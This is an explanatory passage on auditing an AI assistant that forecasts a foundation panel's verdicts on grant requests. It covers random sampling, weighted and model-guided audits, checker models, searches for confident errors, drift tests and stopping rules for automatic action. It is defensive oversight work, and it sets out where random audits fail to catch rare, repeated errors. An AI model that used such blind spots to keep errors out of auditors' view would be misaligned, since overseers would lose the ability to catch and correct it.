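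Because the draw ignores both the forecasts and the content of the cases,

P(wrong | drawn) = P(wrong | not drawn).

A forecaster can do well on the cases sampled for audit and badly on the others only by luck. Requests with misleading cover notes will also make up about the same share of the sample as of incoming requests.

Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. But a convenient sample can easily mislead. If the panel audited the first 50 accepted requests each month and most were routine renewals, a low error rate among them would show little about the rest.

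The guarantee doesn't limit how much harm the assistant does before a random audit finds its mistake. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that a system with feedback on a random 1% of its decisions makes an average of 99 bad decisions before the overseer catches one. If it needs ten such corrections, it makes about 1,000 bad decisions. The foundation keeps 50 of its 100 hearings for audits, so it checks one in 120 of the 6,000 accepted forecasts, and a repeated mistake goes through 119 times on average before an audit catches it. That costs about $18,000 for two-week extensions, at $150 an error, and about $1.2 million for payments to new bank accounts, at $10,000 an error.

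Forecasts that depend on many smaller forecasts are even harder to check. Christiano's example is a system that computes whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. A random check splits the range in half, tests whether the answers for the two halves fit the original answer, and repeats this on a randomly chosen half until it reaches a single number a person can check. If the system's only mistake is to count 1 as a prime, its final answer is always wrong, but the check reaches the number 1 only once in 8,000 tries on average.

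*Active learning for opaque predictors* distinguishes errors that a system keeps making in situations people rarely examine from a small number of errors that are each catastrophic, and it treats the repeated errors as more important. Random audits will eventually find the repeated errors, but they may find a catastrophic one only after it has done its damage.

*Low stakes alignment* sets out when sampling and retraining are enough. Nobody may care much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. The goal is then to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its overseer would want, to the order of

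ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions made before the system can learn from the latest feedback, and T is the total number of decisions. Leaving out constants, this improves on the trivial limit of ρ × T only when T is larger than k². If the foundation retrains once a month, k is 10,000, and T would have to exceed 100 million, which would take more than 800 years. With daily retraining it would take about 11 months. Both figures assume feedback on every decision, which the foundation doesn't have, and Christiano says he can't prove such a bound for neural networks. Still, they show how much the delay matters, even for cheap decisions.

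### What 50 audits can show

If 3% of the accepted forecasts are wrong, auditing 50 of them finds 1.5 errors on average and has about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of finding none. The 90% upper bound on the error rate is 4.5% if the audits find no errors, just below the foundation's 5% limit, but rises to 7.6% if they find one. The audits would therefore fail to show that this forecaster meets the limit in 78% of months.

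Six months of audits yield 300 verdicts. With nine errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%, the same as for the 300 accepted cases on file. By then, however, the oldest audits are six months out of date.

Audits are much worse at finding small groups of errors. If the assistant gets one rare kind of request wrong every time, and six of these arrive each month, the audits include at least one of them in about 5% of months. The chance that a year of audits includes none of them is 55%. On average, audits take about 20 months to find the first one, and the assistant makes about 120 of these errors in that time. When an audit does find one, it will look like any other mistake unless someone reads the case and asks what else it resembles.

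### Auditing costly cases more often

The foundation can audit some kinds of request more often than others and correct for this afterwards. Each error that an audit finds counts as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the draw would select that case. These are *inverse-probability weights*. Suppose the foundation divides its audits evenly between payments to new bank accounts and everything else:

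| | Payments to new accounts | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted forecasts | 300 | 5,700 |
| Audits | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of an audit | 1 in 12 | 1 in 228 |
| Errors found | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated errors | 24 | 228 |

The estimate is 252 errors, or 4.2% of the accepted forecasts. Without the weights, three errors in 50 audits would suggest 6%.

This division suits the foundation if it wants to estimate its monthly loss from errors, but a simple random draw would estimate the overall error rate more precisely. If the true error rates are 8% and 4%, as in the sample, the standard error of the estimated overall rate is 3.7 percentage points with this division and 2.8 with a simple draw. If a wrong payment costs $10,000 and any other error costs $150, the standard error of the estimated monthly loss is about $170,000 with this division and $540,000 with a simple draw, which would include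 only two or three payments.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose cases by the model's uncertainty instead. Let Y be 1 if a forecast is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let f be a model's estimate of the chance that it is wrong. For n accepted forecasts, the estimated error rate is

(1/n) Σ [f + (Y − f) × ξ/π],

where ξ is 1 for audited cases and 0 for the others. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, restate the best choice of π, which is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (Y − f)². If f is accurate, a forecast with a 6% chance of error should get about 2.4 times as many audits as one with a 1% chance, rather than six times as many.

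If f is badly wrong, this method can do worse than a simple draw. Suppose the foundation spends 48 audits on the 2,000 accepted forecasts with the lowest scores and two on the other 4,000, which include 18 transfers that the assistant always gets wrong. In 99% of months, the audits miss all 18. When they find one, it counts as 2,000 errors, because each of those two audits stands for 2,000 forecasts. The estimate is right on average, but in any single month it is too far off to be useful.

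Li and colleagues showed the problem with a US survey, estimating a presidential candidate's approval rate. They trained the prediction model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were unreliable, and choosing people by those estimates gave less precise results than choosing them at random. They then mixed the two rules, in proportions set to guard against errors in the uncertainty estimates, and in this test the mixture did better than either rule alone. Their proof that it does no worse applies to large samples, which the foundation doesn't have. But the foundation can copy the idea by drawing 25 of the 50 audits at random from all 6,000 forecasts. Every case then has at least a 1 in 240 chance of an audit, so no single error can count as more than 240 errors.

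In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing cases to measure how closely a language model's ratings match human ones. Their best result was 41% more precise than random choice. A gain of that size would be useful for 50 audits but hardly change the chance of finding six cases among 6,000.

### Adding a second model's judgment

A second model can check all 6,000 accepted forecasts, and the panel's 50 verdicts can correct its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, the estimated error rate is

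λ × (share of unaudited forecasts the checker calls wrong) + (share of audited forecasts the panel finds wrong) − λ × (share of audited forecasts the checker calls wrong).

Suppose the checker marks 4% of the unaudited forecasts as wrong. Of the 50 audited forecasts, it marks three (6%) as wrong, and the panel finds two (4%) wrong. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 4% + 4% − 6% = 2%. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the panel's verdicts and is 4%. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, even if the checker is biased. But with λ = 1, a poor checker can make the estimate less precise than one based on the verdicts alone, so *PPI++* (2023) sets λ from the data.

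Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. At best, then, 50 audits with a checker no better than the assistant would be as informative as 100 without one. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

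The gain depends on the correlation r between the checker's verdicts and the panel's. With many unaudited cases and the best λ, using the checker is equivalent to multiplying the number of audits by 1/(1 − r²). Suppose 3% of accepted forecasts are wrong, and the checker rejects half of those but also 3% of the right ones. It agrees with the panel almost 96% of the time, yet r² is only 0.15, so 50 audits with the checker are as informative as 59 without it. A checker that approved every forecast would agree with the panel 97% of the time but provide no gain.

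### Searching for confident errors

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that hate speech appears on fewer than 0.1% of web pages. If a classifier correctly identifies 95% of these pages, people would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed.

They therefore paid members of the public to find pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier, with larger rewards when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then split the task so that some workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed.

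For comparison, students checked random pages drawn equally from each band of confidence scores:

| Classifier | Errors among workers' pages | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, while most errors in the samples were close calls. The comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they saw the classifier's answer before submitting a page and could discard pages it got right. But they did find different kinds of error. A new model trained on the workers' pages classified similar pages well, which suggests that the errors followed patterns, though it did poorly on the errors from the samples.

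Software can also direct the search. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, group confident predictions by their features and scores, then check one case from each group. They then keep drawing from the group where the average yield of errors so far, plus a bonus for having had few checks, is highest. In one test, they trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search checked many white chihuahuas and brown dogs but few white cats. On these images it did better than choosing cases at random, choosing the least confident ones or choosing those least like the training data.

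The experiments were much easier than the foundation's problem. They counted any score above 65% as confident and allowed the search to check 20% of the confident cases, which at the foundation would be 1,200 a month. The method also assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Suppose the foundation sorts its 6,000 accepted requests into 30 groups of 200, and one group contains all 180 wrongly approved family transfers. A single check in that group has a 90% chance of finding an error, and the foundation can use the 20 audits left after the first round to confirm the pattern. But if the groups depend only on which form a grantee used, the family transfers will be spread among them, and the search will do no better than a random draw.

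Staff could help by challenging the rules the forecaster appears to follow. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions and asking people to find exceptions. If one rule is that the assistant approves every transfer under $5,000 on the standard form, a staff member may quickly think of an exception, such as a transfer involving the director's brother.

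A search that finds no errors is weak evidence of safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that testers may overlook inputs that users later find, and that a search can require too many resources when failures are extremely rare. The foundation also has to keep errors found through a targeted search out of its calibration set and its estimated error rate, because they aren't a random sample.

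### Moving the threshold after each verdict

*Online conformal methods* use each new verdict to adjust the threshold. For a limit α on unflagged errors as a share of all cases, a simple version is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − α),

where e is 1 if a randomly drawn case turns out to be an unflagged error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. The draw has to include escalated cases. These always count as 0, so they need no hearing. To audit 50 accepted forecasts a month, the foundation would draw about 83 of the 10,000 requests.

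At 60% coverage, a 5% error rate among accepted forecasts is 3% of all cases. With α = 3% and γ = 0.005, each unflagged error raises the threshold by 0.485 percentage points, and every other draw lowers it by 0.015. Adding up the steps over T draws gives

unflagged errors = αT + (last threshold − first threshold)/γ.

The threshold can't rise much above 100%, because once it passes 100% the assistant accepts nothing. If it starts at 94%, a year's 1,000 draws can include at most 30 + 13 = 43 unflagged errors. This limit holds no matter how the requests or the panel's standards change, as long as each verdict arrives before the next adjustment. It applies to the drawn cases and, because they are drawn at random, to the others on average.

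Larger steps tighten the limit but make the threshold unstable. With γ = 0.05, one error would raise the threshold from 94% to almost 99%, and coverage would fall from 60% to about 20%. The rule also can't fix a score that ranks cases badly, as Doku found when updated thresholds didn't help with later film ratings. If the family transfers have the highest scores, a rising threshold removes all the other cases first.

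A separate test can show when the error rate has risen. The foundation starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each audited error and multiplies it by 0.94/0.97 after each correct forecast. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 6% error rate divided by its probability at 3%. If the true rate stays at 3% or below, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if someone checks it after every verdict. If the rate doubles to 6% just as the test begins, the score takes about 250 audits, or five months, to reach 20. If the rate jumps to 20%, it takes about 26 audits. Novelty checks can detect new kinds of request sooner because they don't require verdicts, but they miss changes in the panel's standards.

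### A worse forecaster or a changed panel

When audits find more errors, the cause may lie with the assistant, the panel or the requests. The foundation can find out by going back to old cases. It runs the current assistant again on 20 cases from the calibration set and asks the panel to decide the same cases without seeing its earlier verdicts:

| | Panel repeats its verdicts | Panel reverses many |
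|---|---|---|
| **Assistant repeats its forecasts** | New kinds of request are the likely cause | The panel's standards have changed |
| **Assistant's forecasts differ** | The assistant has changed | Both have changed |

The 20 hearings take 30 hours, a fifth of the panel's month. The cases should resemble those on which errors have increased, because a new policy on flights won't affect verdicts on reporting deadlines. Some reversals are ordinary inconsistency, but if the panel normally reverses itself on 5% of cases, four or more reversals in 20 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

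The repair depends on what has changed. If the assistant has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model, the old verdicts are still valid, and the foundation can restore the earlier version or recalibrate the new one. If new kinds of request have arrived, the panel should hear those itself until it has enough verdicts to calibrate on. If the panel's standards have changed, the affected verdicts are out of date, and keeping them in the file would teach the assistant a policy the panel has abandoned.

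Before the foundation discards any verdicts, it should show the panel the reversals. The members may say they now refuse flights on principle, in which case they can write a rule. Or they may find that they were in a hurry, or that months of hearing mainly doubtful cases have made them suspicious of ordinary ones. The assistant should learn the changes that the panel endorses on review, and the panel should correct the rest.

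### When to stop automatic action

The foundation should choose its stopping rules before it needs them, while nobody has a backlog to protect. For example:

| Sign | What stops |
|---|---|
| An audit finds a wrong payment of $10,000 or more that all three members would have refused | Automatic action on that kind of request |
| The panel reverses at least four of 20 old verdicts | Automatic action on the affected kinds of request |
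| The score in the drift test reaches 20 | All automatic action except safe defaults |
| The assistant's forecasts on old cases change after a model update | All automatic action except safe defaults |
| The panel misses its audits, or someone replaces the random draw with chosen cases | All automatic action except safe defaults |

Missed audits belong on the list because the foundation could otherwise mistake a month without audits for one in which audits found no errors.

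A general stop would leave the panel with far more requests than it can hear, so the foundation should choose a safe default for each kind of request in advance. The assistant can go on forecasting without acting, and the panel can audit a random sample of the forecasts the assistant would have accepted. Forty-five right forecasts in a row would again support a 5% limit on the error rate with 90% confidence. A forecaster with a true error rate of 1% would pass that test about 64% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 10% would pass less than 1% of the time.
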